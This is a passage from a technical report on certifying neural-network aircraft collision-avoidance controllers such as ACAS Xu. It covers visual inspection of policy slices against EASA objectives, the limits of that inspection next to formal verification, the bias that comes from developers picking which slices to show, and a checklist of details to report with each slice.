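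The table lists the objectives in EASA's 2024 concept paper to which slices seem most relevant. The last column assesses what slices could add, and EASA hasn't endorsed that assessment. The "operational design domain" is the full range of conditions in which the component has to work.

| Objective | What EASA asks of the applicant | What slices could add |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-02 | state what each group needs explained, to link inputs to outputs, find remaining bias and support the absence of unintended behaviour | show the link and expose some bias, but not establish absence |
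| EXP-03 | document the explanation methods used | count as one such method |
| LM-10 | verify the model against its requirements, with test cases for every requirement | help word the requirements |
| LM-12 | verify stability across the whole operational design domain, including edge and corner cases | show where small input errors change the advisory |
| LM-13 | verify robustness, including inputs outside the domain and inputs chosen to cause errors | suggest places to search |
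| SU-02 | identify and reduce the extra uncertainty from replacing a detailed model with a simpler one | show where network and table disagree |

Visual inspection could therefore help meet the explainability objectives but not the verification ones. EASA's examples of explanation methods, such as maps of the pixels that influenced a result, come mainly from image recognition. It calls them illustrative, so an applicant could propose slices instead. Slices wouldn't be enough alone, because EASA considers explanation impractical without prior confidence in the model's performance.

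SU-02 concerns surrogate models, which imitate a slower and more detailed model. EASA has engineering simulations in mind, but a network that replaces a score table raises the same problems. EASA warns that sharp jumps can make a surrogate hard to build, and the jump created by the penalty on COC caused large errors in the 2018 ACAS Xu networks. A map of score errors beside the two policy slices could reasonably document such errors.

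The applicant needs a method other than slices to show coverage. If the system rounds its inputs to grid points, as Christensen and colleagues' does, a computer can check every point. Otherwise the obvious candidate is formal verification. In *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance*, EASA and Collins Aerospace (2023) concluded that it can assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They demonstrated this on a network that maintenance staff use on the ground to estimate how long mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. They recommended no particular tool and called for more work on larger networks.

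EASA's 2024 paper was similarly cautious, describing formal methods as promising for robustness but limited to local evaluations. That description is out of date for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu. The best tools now settle every ACAS Xu search in the yearly competition, including one that covers a network's entire input space. It may take a while for the approval documents to reflect this, although EASA knows the example well, having chosen ACAS Xu as one of three test cases for its research project on approving machine learning.

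The draft joint standard is less promising for slices. Its committee describes the approach as performance-based, with requirements for performance, data quality and process. The standard does not cover human factors, on which EUROCAE is preparing a separate report. A slice might illustrate a performance shortfall, but someone would still have to measure it.

### Nobody has measured how well experts read them

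All of these uses assume that an expert who looks at a faulty slice will notice the fault. None of the studies of ACAS Xu, HorizontalCAS or VerticalCAS described so far tested this. They evaluated controllers and left readers to interpret the plots.

The closest evidence is the DeepSafe study, in which the networks' developers informally judged a few counterexamples. It had no comparison group and doesn't show whether the developers would have found the errors themselves.

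Results from experiments with other visual explanations would apply only partly to slices. A map that highlights the inputs behind one decision explains that decision, whereas a slice shows thousands of decisions and leaves the reader to judge them. Aviation experts also differ from the volunteers who usually take part in such experiments. A pilot knows what a sensible manoeuvre looks like but may mistake the COC hole next to an unavoidable collision for a serious defect. A specialist in dynamic programming would recognise the hole but might accept a turn that no pilot would fly.

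A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. The folded ACAS Xu tables provide realistic faults, since their advisories differ from the original ones in known places. Pilots and engineers would see a mix of faulty and correct panels and mark anything that looked wrong. They would then predict the advisory at headings they hadn't seen, while a second group made the same predictions from a written description of the controller. The predictions would test for the main risk, which is that readers assume the rest of the policy looks like the part they saw.

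Such a test should report false alarms as well as hits, because a reader who marks every odd shape would find every fault. It would also need many planted faults. If readers noticed 40 out of 50, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points, even if the observations were independent.

### What inspection finds that a verifier doesn't

A verifier can only search for violations of written requirements. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties describes the pockets or the suspicious weak left turn that Sotoudeh and Thakur found by looking at plots. They had to see these faults before they could write the requirements for their repairs.

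The best reason to keep inspecting slices, even when formal tools are fast, is that people can often recognise a bad manoeuvre easily, while a complete specification of good collision avoidance is extremely hard to write. Many of these people have never used a verifier. An air traffic controller with the right set of panels might spot in a minute a problem that a verification team would never have thought to check for.

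Inspection is also relatively inexpensive, since the slices take minutes to compute and the main expense is the experts' time. Slices also reveal mistakes in the requirements and the code. A proof that succeeds because someone entered a heading with the wrong sign looks correct, but the error is visible in a slice because the alert region is on the wrong side of the ownship.

### How a clean set of slices misleads

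All methods miss some faults, but a sampled slice gives no sign that it has missed one. A verifier that runs out of time reports "unknown", whereas a slice that misses a pocket of faulty advisories looks the same as it would if the pocket did not exist. The slice is also persuasive because it resembles a map of the airspace around the aircraft.

Slices can mislead even people who know the system well. In the safe-regions study, the researchers were satisfied with their networks' slices, but their verification then found thousands of counterexamples.

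Selection makes this much worse, because the developer normally decides which slices go into a report and has good reason to prefer clean ones, perhaps without noticing. Suppose one controller has a visible fault in one slice out of ten, and another has none. The table shows how well a clean set of slices distinguishes the two.

| Slices in the report | Chance that the faulty controller looks clean | Strength of evidence for the faultless one |
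|---|---|---|
| the 4 tidiest out of 40 | nearly 100% | none |
| 4 at random | 66% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 40 at random | 1.5% | 68 to 1 |
| 40 at random, with readers who notice half the faults | 13% | 8 to 1 |

Four hand-picked slices provide no evidence here, because almost any controller could supply four that look good. Four random slices provide little. Forty random slices are good evidence against faults that appear in one slice in ten, but a careless reader will miss most of that evidence. One in ten is also a high fault rate. If the rate were one in a thousand, a faulty controller would pass even the 40-slice test 96% of the time.

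The best protection is to let someone other than the developer choose the slices. An applicant could give the authority the final controller and plotting code, and the authority could pick its own headings, speeds and taus. This would fit EASA's September 2026 paper, which suggests that authorities ask, among other questions, what they can review directly and what needs independent assessment. A published random seed is an easier substitute, as long as the developer commits to it before plotting anything.

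The plotting code should also be checked. In the same paper, EASA proposes that AI-based tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If safety-related work relies on unverified output, the tool should be qualified to match the risk. A plotting script usually isn't an AI tool, but the same reasoning applies, so if a safety case relies on a slice, a second program should reproduce it.

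### What to report with every slice

The checklist below is long for a single figure, but most entries stay the same across a set of figures. The example uses the Left Abeam slice from earlier, with invented entries for selection, inspection and anomalies.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller version | release or file checksum, table or network, and whether the highest or lowest score wins | original ACAS Xu network 1_1, lowest score wins |
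| Additions | in-flight penalties, forbidden transitions, fusion rule, coordination messages | none |
| Fixed inputs | every value, with unit and sign convention, and the position, heading and speed of each fixed intruder | relative heading −24.6° (left positive), ownship 954.6 ft/s, intruder 1,050 ft/s, tau 0 s, previous advisory COC |
| Plane | the two varying inputs, the window and the direction of each axis | intruder position, 0 to 30,000 ft ahead, 10,000 ft to either side |
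| Method | grid spacing and interpolation rule, or the exact tool and its numerical precision | 100 ft grid, 60,501 points, no smoothing |
| Code check | a result that the plotting code reproduces | COC, weak right, strong right and strong left along the line to the left |
| Selection | who chose the slices, by what rule and when, and how many they plotted and left out | reviewer chose 40 after the final training run; all 40 in the appendix |
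| Inspection | who looked, their expertise and how long they took | two pilots and one engineer, separately, 30 s per panel |
| Anomalies | location, tests, cause and resolution of each, including harmless and unexplained ones | strong-left pocket 6,000 ft ahead; present in an exact plot, absent from the table; network retrained |
| Changes since | which slices led to a change, and which new ones someone checked afterwards | retrained network checked on 40 new random slices; one border shift still unexplained |
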